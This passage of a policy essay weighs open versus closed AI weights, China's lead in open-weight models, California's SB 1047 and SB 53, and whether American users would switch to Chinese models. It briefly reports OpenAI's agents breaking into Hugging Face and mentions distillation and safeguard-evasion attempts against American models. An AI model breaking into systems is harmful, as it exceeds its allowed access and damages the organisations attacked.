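The usual reply to Zuckerberg is that a leak is partial, slow and costly, whereas publication gives everyone the whole model at once. This is true of distillation. The distiller has to collect and pay for millions of answers, keep its access, and train its own model, and the result is an imitation. It has to repeat the process when a better model appears. If the original model's weights were public, the distiller could query it without limit on its own machines, and nobody could cut off its access or hide the model's reasoning. It might even skip distillation and fine-tune the original.

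The reply is weaker against theft, because a thief gets the complete model. Theft differs from publication mainly in that it may fail and that it gives the model to one party instead of everyone. People who worry chiefly about the Chinese government, and believe it can steal any model it wants, therefore have little reason to prefer closed weights, while people who worry about terrorists and criminals have a strong reason to prefer them.

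A closed developer can also detect some of the use that gets around its restrictions. One user who relied on Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a single person was getting answers from Claude, and Anthropic judged that this user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The case supports Zuckerberg, because a closed American model still reached the kind of user it was supposed to exclude. But Anthropic found out and could act on the accounts, whereas no American company would have known if the user had been running downloaded weights.

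Supporters of closed models add that developers should respond to bad security by improving it, not by giving the models away. American developers have started to do this for distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about it in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the same view. According to the Bloomberg reporters Shepard and Eastland, he rejects a ban on open weights but asks for strong chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory testing of both open and closed models.

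The benefit of better security depends on how else China could get the capability. Commey's formula, e^(−λt), gives the share still denied after time t, where λ is the rate of finding a substitute. If the routes to a substitute are independent, λ is the sum of their rates. If theft accounts for 0.35 of the illustrative total of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, perfect security would raise the share still denied after one year from 39 to 55 percent. If theft accounts for only 0.05, the share would rise to 41 percent, because the adversary would have built or distilled a substitute anyway. Publishing the weights reduces the share to zero on the first day, whatever the other rates are.

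The best evidence that withholding works is that Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were available only to selected users. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, which was on general sale, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. So the premise that withholding is useless is false if it means that closed models leak regardless of what their developers do. It is closer to the truth for models on general sale with weak safeguards, because customers can still collect their answers even though the weights are private.

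However, Zhipu closed much of the gap by other means. The House committees cite an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu had apparently not distilled Mythos, though answers from weaker American models may have helped. Withholding the American model delayed China by only months on that ability, and Zhipu did not need theft to catch up.

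## What China's lead shows about the predictions

People who made the China argument predicted that limits on American releases would let China lead. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, no federal limit on publishing weights took effect, and Chinese developers came to lead in open weights anyway. Because China took the lead without the limits that were supposed to cause it, people on both sides can present the outcome as proof that they were right.

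### Where China stood in June 2024

Chinese open models were already strong while California was debating the bill. Jeremy Howard (2024) named Meta's Llama 3 70b as one of the world's strongest open models in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a June 17 article for the research company Answer.AI. But he considered two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 2 72b and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, "generally stronger".

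He gave no benchmark for this ranking, and it was out of date five weeks later, when Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3 70b. That month, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The two countries probably had similarly capable open-weight models that summer, and an informed person could have expected China to take the lead regardless of what California did.

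Howard also made the prediction that a16z's letter to Wiener left out. He wrote that if California restricted open models, Americans who wanted full access to a model would have to rely increasingly on Chinese software. He thought the bill as written would cover almost no large models, but that on a broader reading it would block the release of all of them, because nobody can show that a model will stay safe after strangers modify it. He wanted the state to regulate the systems people deploy rather than the release of weights.

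By mid-2025, Andrew Ng, who had opposed SB 1047, was writing that the top open models were mostly Chinese and the top closed models were still American, according to Jiang's *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead*. That December, 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena.

The gap in size was even wider in 2026. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarizes a Hugging Face study of the first seven months of the year. The largest open model that Chinese laboratories released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. A bigger model isn't always better, but this is a big change from June 2024, when the largest open model available was American, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

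China did not take the lead in closed models. In late November 2026, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. a16z's campaign site had warned that China would take the lead "on AI development" as a whole, which has not happened. Howard's warning, however, has largely come true. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters in the Hugging Face study were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular hardware.

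### What the outcome can test

The prediction "if California passes this bill, China will lead" could have been proven wrong only if the bill had become law and China had not led. Because the bill was vetoed, the prediction can't be proven wrong. The same is true of Daniel Kokotajlo's opposing prediction that if the bill became law, there would be no slowdown of the kind critics expected.

But opponents offered their prediction as a reason to reject the bill, and a Chinese lead is a reason to reject a limit only if the limit makes that lead more likely, earlier or larger. The campaign site's claim that the bill would "let China take the lead" implies that China would not have taken the lead without the bill, and China's lead is evidence against that.

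Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2024 gave China a 30 percent chance of leading in open weights without a limit and a 90 percent chance with one. The limit would then have added 60 percentage points. China went on to lead without a limit, which is a reason to think 30 percent was too low. If the person now puts that chance at 70 percent, the limit could have added at most 30 points, because no chance exceeds 100 percent. One outcome can't settle what the right number was, but any upward revision reduces the most that a limit could have added.

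| Who predicted it | Condition | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z's campaign site | SB 1047 passes | China takes the lead in AI development | The bill failed, and China leads only in open weights |
| Howard | California restricts open release | Americans rely more on Chinese models | No such restriction, but Americans rely more on Chinese models |
| Yann LeCun | SB 1047 passes | Meta is fine, but startups die | The bill failed, Meta withheld weights for other reasons, and startups used Chinese ones |
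| Daniel Kokotajlo | SB 1047 passes | The feared slowdown does not appear | Untested |

Meta came closer to testing the argument than any legislature did. It launched its flagship model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, without publishing the weights, and didn't release an open version until October 15. For startups that wanted to download Meta's best model during those six months, the effect was the same as a ban. They could still use Chinese substitutes that were good enough for real products, as Cursor did when it built on Moonshot's Kimi, so premise 3 held.

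Meta's retreat is weaker evidence that withholding American weights drives users to China, because many developers switched while Meta was still publishing its weights. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, developers had been uploading more models based on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's work than on major American and European models since January 2025, half a year before Meta signaled any change.

### Two claims of vindication

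Mark Zuckerberg repeated the prediction in an essay on August 10, 2026. He wrote that "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead (quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove the hurdles holding back American ones.

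Opponents of limits were right about Chinese developers. In 2024 they could only guess that China would produce good substitutes and keep publishing them, and it did both. But they go too far when they blame China's lead on American regulation, because the limits they had warned about never took effect. Zuckerberg's standard, that a one-month delay is dangerous, is also hard to reconcile with Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private for six months.

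Supporters of limits can fairly say that defeating SB 1047 did not preserve an American lead in open weights. China took the lead without any American law against publishing them. But this does not show that such a law would have been harmless. Under one, China's lead might have come sooner or been larger, and some of the American models that were released might have stayed private.

Another complaint is that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian writes about the speed of frontier development, where America leads, but the debate over open weights has a similar pattern. In 2024, opponents of limits on open weights said these would make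 America lose its lead. In August 2026, when China already led in open weights, Zuckerberg still warned that slower releases could put American leadership at risk.

Restricting American open weights does less for safety when comparable Chinese weights are available, so China's lead gives opponents a stronger argument than they had in 2024 that restrictions would be futile. It also weakens their claim that restrictions would lose America users, since America has fewer left to lose. Someone who makes both claims with equal force regardless of which country is ahead has probably not adjusted either one to the evidence.

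### Why Meta closed its models and reopened them

Zuckerberg signaled the change in a blog post at the end of July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A year earlier he had written that open models would be safer than the alternatives. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his argument that governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had similar models.

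He had said on a podcast in 2024 that open release might stop being safe if capabilities changed significantly, so the safety explanation is not just an afterthought. But Meta also had commercial reasons to change course. Its Llama 4 models did badly in 2025, and the company later admitted that it had used specialized, unreleased versions to raise their benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). The Greek news site ot.gr (2026) attributes the change of strategy to the reception of Llama 4. Meta then hired an expensive new team and prioritized models that it could "keep proprietary and charge users for access", in the words of an article carried by Jewish World Review.

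Meta does not seem to have given that last reason. Doing so would be a reversal, because Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. That was true only while Meta had no plans to sell access itself.

If safety had been the only obstacle, one would expect a more capable model to be harder to release than an older one. Yet Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. Meta can answer that its precautions had improved. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against its own release criteria. Zuckerberg also promised that an independent board would have the power to approve those criteria.

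The commercial explanation fits the timing somewhat better. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company in third or fourth place gives up less by publishing its model than the company with the best closed model would, and it can gain attention, developers and a political argument.

Meta's choices matter more than most companies' because it had been the main American publisher of large open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their best models closed throughout. American companies had the best models in the world, so their weakness in open weights came mainly from choosing not to release them rather than from a lack of ability.

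The American companies that did publish in 2026 mostly earned their money from other businesses. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each posted more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months, far more than any other organization, and tuned many of these models to their own hardware. Only some of this was original work. Nvidia trained the 561-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, while AMD posted converted versions of very large models but no large base model of its own. In December, Amazon, which rents out computing power, announced its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted there, said that open models may increase use of a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them is uncertain.

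### Why Chinese companies kept publishing

Some Chinese companies have the same motive as Amazon. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and a business that adopts Qwen may then rent Alibaba's computers. Moonshot has a different reason. A company that can't serve millions of foreign customers itself loses little by letting others serve them, and according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, publishing Kimi K3 could spread it far beyond the computing infrastructure that Moonshot controls.

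Once a few companies published good models, the rest came under pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Licenses also loosened. In 2024, Alibaba restricted the largest version of Qwen 2.5 to research, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, but in 2025 it published Qwen3 under a standard license that allows almost any use. Ng described the competition among Chinese companies as a "Darwinian life-or-death struggle", which may explain the speed of their releases better than any government plan.

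The Chinese government encouraged openness. Its 2017 national AI plan endorsed open source, and later plans told local governments and universities to support it. From the New World described China as subsidizing an open-source ecosystem, but Meinhardt and colleagues describe the support as mostly indirect, through a favorable environment, trained engineers and computing infrastructure, although some local governments have begun to fund open-source work. DeepSeek, whose R1 model did the most to make Chinese open weights famous, seems to have received little or no direct state support before it succeeded.

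State support also does not easily explain why China's lead appeared in 2025. Beijing had been promoting open source for years when the best-known open models were still American. Washington also promoted it before tightening the chip controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Beijing's policy may still have helped China take the lead.

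Jin and colleagues propose that American chip controls made openness more attractive to Chinese developers. Those who could not count on getting the best chips or using foreign services would have had more use for models that they could run on whatever hardware they had and improve together. To test this, the researchers counted forks of language-model repositories on GitHub. A fork is a copy that a developer makes to work on a project themselves. Around major American policy events, repositories associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each (about one every seven weeks), compared with 0.012 (about one every year and a half) for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

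This association does not prove that the controls caused the increase. Important AI releases often came at about the same time as controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the month after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 a week after the Biden administration issued its Diffusion Rule. Comparing Chinese repositories with American ones removes the effect of a worldwide surge of interest, but not of a surge that was stronger in China. Forks also measure what developers do with code that is already public, whereas China's lead depends on companies' decisions to publish weights.

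Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible and fits what Moonshot did. If it is right, an American restriction on selling hardware contributed to China's lead in open weights. That is little evidence of what would happen if Washington restricted the publication of American models. Chip controls can also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to publish, even as they make those companies more willing to publish. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

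### Whether the fear of regulation was enough

Some opponents of limits attribute China's lead to political hostility, which they say discouraged American developers even though no limit became law. The newsletter From the New World made this claim after the veto of SB 1047 and before President Trump returned to office. It cited Biden's executive order on AI, a bill that had come close to "effectively" banning open-source AI, and the cost of compliance.

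In principle, a company might drop an open release because it expected a law that never came, since training a large model takes months of planning and a great deal of money. But the newsletter's evidence for this is poor. Its only figure is a Google engineer's estimate that his team spent about half its engineering hours on diversity in Gemini, a closed model, and no law on open weights required that work. The newsletter also acknowledges that NTIA had declined to recommend restrictions.

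Meta's behavior suggests otherwise. It published Llama 3.1, then its largest open model, in July 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047. It announced its more cautious policy a year later, ten months after the veto and six months after Trump revoked Biden's order. If fear of regulation had been the main reason, Meta would probably have held back when the threat was greatest. A delayed effect is possible, since companies plan ahead, but nothing in Zuckerberg's stated reasons suggests it.

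His complaints in August 2026 are a little closer to the newsletter's claim. According to ot.gr, the American restrictions he criticized included limits on using data and on distillation. Nolan also reports his view that Chinese rivals have an advantage in training data. These complaints are about what American developers may use to train a model. A company can have them even if the law leaves it free to publish the result, and removing a safety limit would not address them. The distillation complaint also does not apply to every open model, since Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distilling its own Muse Spark.

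### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

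Under this state law on frontier AI, American companies released their largest open models yet. Thinking Machines Lab of San Francisco released Inkling, with 952 billion parameters. Meta followed in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model that any American company had released. The law evidently did not drive such releases out of California.

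Large open releases under SB 53 are evidence against general warnings that any regulation would end open release. But SB 53 is a mild test of those warnings because it imposes only a light duty, and premise 2 was never likely to be true of such a law. The releases don't show what Meta would have done under SB 1047, which could have made it responsible for other people's modifications.

SB 53 may not have treated Muse Spark Open as a frontier model. Like SB 1047, it sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 42 billion active parameters would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers usually train on tens of trillions. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds more operations, possibly many more. But a model with very many parameters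 can stay under the threshold if it uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

If Muse Spark Open falls below 10^26 operations, SB 1047's main threshold would not have covered it either, although a state agency could have changed that threshold starting in 2027. In 2024, critics expected growing computing budgets to bring the next large open models under the bill. Developers have since adopted designs that need much less computing power for a model of a given size, so SB 1047 might have restricted fewer open releases than either side assumed.

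SB 53 is also unlikely to explain why Meta closed its models. Zuckerberg announced the change two months before Newsom signed the law, though the bill was already before the legislature. The law's effect on other developers is harder to judge, because companies seldom disclose which models they decide not to publish or their legal reasons for withholding them. A clearer test would require a law that can stop a release and a developer with a model it wanted to publish.

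## Whether users would move to Chinese models

If a law did stop the release of an American open-weight model, the people waiting for it would move to Chinese weights, according to premise 4. But they could instead pay for a closed American service, keep using older American weights, or download a model from a third country, such as one of Mistral's.

### The substitution share

The premise depends on one quantity: of the users the unreleased American model would have had, the share that turns to Chinese weights. Suppose that 100 businesses would have used the model. They might divide in either of these ways:

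| Where the 100 businesses go | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese weights | 20 | 80 |
| Closed American services | 50 | 10 |
| Older American weights | 20 | 5 |
| Models from other countries | 10 | 5 |

With the low share, American developers keep 70 of the 100 businesses. With the high share they keep 15.

We can't tell from the popularity of Chinese models which case is closer to the truth. Suppose another 900 businesses already use AI, and 540 (60 percent) use Chinese models. A survey before the law would find 60 percent in both cases. After the law, 560 of 1,000 businesses would use Chinese models in the low case and 620 in the high case, a difference of six percentage points. Nobody could attribute a difference that small to the law, because the market changes so fast.

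The share depends on why the 100 businesses would have picked the American model when Chinese ones were available. Most would probably go to another American product if they wanted the model because it was American, but to Chinese weights if they wanted it because they could download it and it was slightly better than the Chinese models. The share would be 60 percent if the 100 split as the other 900 did, but their preference for the American model is a reason to doubt that they would.

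Economists who study mergers call this kind of share a diversion ratio. They estimate it by asking customers for their second choice or by watching where customers go when a product disappears. Nobody seems to have published either kind of estimate for open-weight models. The available figures record first choices, so they are only indirect evidence.

### OpenRouter's traffic

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. Two of them are easy to confuse because both are close to 60 percent. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that in the summer of 2026 Chinese models handled close to 60 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, counting customers worldwide, nearly triple their share in January. Uren (2026) reports that in August American customers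 sent 60 percent of their token requests to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Chinese open-weight models therefore received between 30 and 60 percent of American customers' token requests.

OpenRouter's data does not cover models that companies run on their own machines, so the House committees that investigated Chinese models warned that such data could "drastically understate" their use. But the data also leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic and people who subscribe to ChatGPT, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts*, a summary of a technology talk show, puts OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1 to 2 percent and says its traffic leans toward open models. This is a weak source, but if it is roughly right, 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic is about 1 percent of the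 world's.

Some advocates treat these figures as describing the whole market. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion piece by members of a16z, claims that Chinese open models reached 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, citing research by the firm and OpenRouter. That research probably used OpenRouter's own traffic, in which case the figure describes only one marketplace. The piece also cites a16z partner Martin Casado's estimate that 80 percent of developers who use open-source AI tools build with Chinese models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* attributes the same percentage to "a report", which makes it sound firmer than one investor's estimate.

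Tokens are also a poor way to count users. According to Rogin and Frankel, developers favor Chinese open models for large batch jobs and for agents, which call a model repeatedly. A company that sorts ten million documents can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions. Low prices encourage such jobs. Uren, summarizing the House committees' report, writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. At that ratio, a company that sent 60 percent of its tokens to Chinese models would spend less than 5 percent of its AI budget on them.

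### What businesses and startups use

Chinese models look much less important in spending records. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July 2026, 6.1 percent of the customers that bought AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic had a share of 43.5 percent and OpenAI 39.7 percent, and both were still growing.

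The 6.1 percent includes customers who ran American open models on those platforms. It leaves out companies that host model weights themselves and companies that buy a product built on a Chinese model. A business that pays for Cursor, for example, may be using Moonshot's Kimi without paying a model-serving platform.

Startups seem to rely on open weights much more. On July 22, 2026, the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 startups and other companies, wrote to the Trump administration to oppose a ban on Chinese models. Its letter cited a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. Nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their production work on open-weight models, usually through American hosting companies or on their own hardware.

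Exame's *Imposto sobre IA* (2026) points out that nobody had independently verified this figure. The association was using it to argue against a ban, and Y Combinator had signed the letter. Founders who depended on open models may also have been more likely to respond. The figure covers open-weight models from every country, so it doesn't show how many startups use Chinese ones.

Seven months earlier, a Y Combinator partner said that Anthropic's closed Claude models were the most popular among Y Combinator's latest startups (Sherry, 2025, *The AI Models That Top Startups Are Suddenly Choosing Over ChatGPT*). Both claims can be true, since a startup may use several models, and half of the companies in the survey did not run mostly on open weights. Together, they suggest that many founders could fall back on a closed American service.

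Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if the government banned Chinese models, and added, "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic" (The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026)). But a limit on American releases alone would leave Chinese weights available, and a founder who considers Anthropic too expensive would have good reason to use them.

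A broader survey suggests that many developers who try open models don't come to depend on them. The research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers worldwide in May 2026 and found that, of those adding AI to their applications, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. But only 51 percent of open-model users ran them in production, compared with 63 percent of closed-model users. So about 40 percent of these developers ran open models in production, and about 45 percent ran closed ones.

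The difference was larger at big companies, where 57 percent of developers using open models and 73 percent of those using closed ones had reached production. Developers had trouble deploying, scaling and maintaining open models. They would have had many of the same problems with a withheld American model if it had been released, so some who downloaded it would have gone back to a closed service anyway.

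### The House inquiry

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated why American companies choose Chinese models. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, how they had chosen them, and what they had discussed with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July they sent a similar request to DoorDash. Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal test records, received classified briefings, and met privately with federal agencies, industry representatives and researchers.

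Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash all said they chose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, according to Uren. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called the model "fast and cheap". Anysphere built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

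In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee concluded that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. They also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative with the price and performance companies wanted.

Three companies are too few to show how common such choices are. Airbnb and Anysphere had already disclosed their use of Chinese models, so they were not a random sample. The chairmen had strong views from the start. The April letter to Airbnb, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026), accused American firms of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". But the companies' own reasons are believable, because admitting to Congress that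 they preferred a Chinese product was not in their interest.

Anysphere's choice is the most useful of the three for judging whether users would switch to Chinese models, because the company could have used an American open-weight model. Tunguz, a venture investor, notes that Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old at the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss was eight months old. By his count, leading American open models were eight months old on average and leading Chinese ones seven weeks. He considers eight months "three generations of models". This suggests that few customers who need an open model close to the frontier would stay with older American ones.

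Other companies have moved from closed American models to Chinese open-weight models. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters built a model from Qwen for document-review work it had done with Claude. The legal technology company Harvey used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and has now built its own model on Kimi K3. Closed models had been doing this work, so they were evidently capable of much of it. The companies switched because they preferred to adapt a model of their own, and they might have chosen an American open-weight model if one had been as good.

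### Scientific papers

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) measured which models scientists in China and elsewhere used. The study searched about 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Trained classifiers then removed false matches (such as "solar" where it did not refer to the model SOLAR), mentions of models not used in the research, and statements that AI had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

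Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. A study comparing ten models may include Qwen only because readers expect it, whereas scientists who use a single family had to choose it. In the first half of 2026, 44.2 percent of the single-family papers used OpenAI's GPT models, down from 80.9 percent in 2023. Another 22 percent used Qwen, 8.6 percent used Llama, 3 percent used DeepSeek and 0.7 percent used gpt-oss. About three-fifths of the papers that used an open-weight family used a Chinese one.

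Scientists in China account for much of this. Dunivin estimated how often each group chose each kind of model in 2026, after adjusting for publication date and field:

| Authors' link to China | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Scientists who used open-weight models and had no observed link to China chose a non-Chinese model twice as often as a Chinese one. They matter more to the China argument than the worldwide total because they are the users America is more likely to lose. However, their preference for non-Chinese models does not show which models they would use if those were unavailable. A scientist who prefers Llama might still pick Qwen as a second choice.

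Dunivin could identify the country of a first or last author for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 77 percent of all single-family papers. If many of the remaining Qwen papers came from outside China, the 9.2 percent figure is too low. Papers also appear some time after the research, so the figures underestimate the use of newer models.

Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent in 2026, after Meta's models fell behind and the company became more cautious about publishing them. This resembles what would happen if a law stopped an American developer from releasing new weights. But scientists were also moving away from GPT models, so Qwen's growth doesn't show how many had given up Llama.

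### Why users choose these models

In their letter to DoorDash, the House chairmen acknowledged that a company might want Chinese weights for their competitive capabilities, lower costs, and greater customization, and to depend less on a few providers (House Homeland Security Committee). Closed American services can match some of these advantages better than others.

Nolan reports that Z.ai planned to charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens. A closed developer could match the Chinese price by selling a smaller model or accepting a lower profit. But it sets the price of its own model, while several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete for customers. These prices also leave out the hardware and staff that companies must pay for if they host a model themselves.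 According to Uren, the House report did not evaluate those costs.

Closed services perform better, although Chinese models have sometimes come close. Rogin and Frankel report that Kimi K3 was three points behind the best closed American model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026. Many businesses don't need the best model. Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, and Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay a premium when a cheaper model is good enough. This supports NTIA's expectation that narrow restrictions would have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

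**Customization.** A closed service can offer some customization, as Harvey's earlier products show. But Airbnb told the House committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", compared with "full flexibility" from open ones. A company that adapts open weights can also move the adapted model to another host. Huxiu's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Developers who adapt open models are among the least likely to accept a closed service instead.

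Users can't run a closed model on their own computers while its developer keeps the weights. The developer can promise not to store a hospital's records, but the hospital has to trust that promise. A closed service's safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders used an open model of Chinese origin. Rogin and Frankel quote its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that the guardrails on hosted models prevented cybersecurity work. An American open-weight model with the same abilities could also have done the job.

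Companies also worry about relying on a single provider that could cut off their access. Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* reports that the export-control dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models made it seem more urgent for customers to have alternatives they could control. A company can reduce this risk by using several closed services, but all of them could still raise prices or cut off access, whereas weights it has downloaded would keep working.

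### What limits substitution

Some users can't move to Chinese models even if they want to. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the House committees want to exclude Chinese models more broadly. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists other measures under discussion, including disclosure requirements and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. A regulator's warning could stop a bank from using a Chinese model even if using it remained legal.

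Every such rule reduces the substitution share, because it pushes people toward closed American services or older American weights. But security concerns do not always stop companies from using Chinese weights. DoorDash told the committees that it treated the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checked that nobody had altered the files, and used several overlapping safeguards.

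Chinese licenses may also become less attractive. The House committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30 percent of the resulting revenue, according to Nolan. A small startup might be exempt from a license fee but still pay more if its hosting company passed on the cost.

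Most users lack the hardware to run Chinese models as large as Kimi K3 themselves. This reduces the share who would switch to Chinese models only if the restricted American model would have been easier to run. A business that could have run an American model of the same size can also run K3. Someone who wanted a model for a laptop could choose a smaller Chinese one. Others can pay an American company to host K3, though they give up some of the privacy and control of running it locally.

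Beijing could limit the supply of Chinese open-weight models. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release (CNAS (2026)). A ban would limit premises 3 and 4, because users can't move to weights that Chinese developers don't publish.

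The ministry's talks did not stop Moonshot from uploading Kimi K3's full weights on July 27, a day early, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Ten days before the upload, President Xi Jinping had publicly encouraged open source. Chinese companies also still have commercial reasons to publish weights. Besides bringing in cloud customers, popular releases help startups attract investors and talent, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* explains.

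Even a ban on new releases would leave the existing Chinese weights in circulation. They would become less useful as better models appeared, and by Tunguz's estimate would be three generations old after eight months. Customers who want a model close to the frontier would switch to closed services sooner than those who use an older model for simple tasks. If Beijing restricted only its most advanced models, users of smaller ones might hardly notice.

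### Which users would move

The premise that users would move to Chinese models fits companies that build products by adapting a model, such as Anysphere and Harvey. They want recent weights, can afford engineers to work on them, and are mostly free to use Chinese ones. A closed service gives them less control, and an older American model may make their product worse than a competitor's. A substitution share closer to 80 percent than 20 percent is plausible for these companies, though no one has measured it.

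The argument that users would move to Chinese models also fits startups that process large amounts of text and care mainly about price, at least until closed developers offer something comparably cheap. It fits security teams that need a model without a provider's restrictions, and it fits organizations that have to keep data on their own machines, unless their security rules also forbid Chinese software.

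The premise that users would move to Chinese models applies poorly to federal agencies and their contractors, because rules may prevent them from using those models. It is also weaker for large businesses that already have contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic and would use an American open model only for occasional experiments. Scientists outside China fall in between, since many want open weights but most who use them have so far chosen non-Chinese models.

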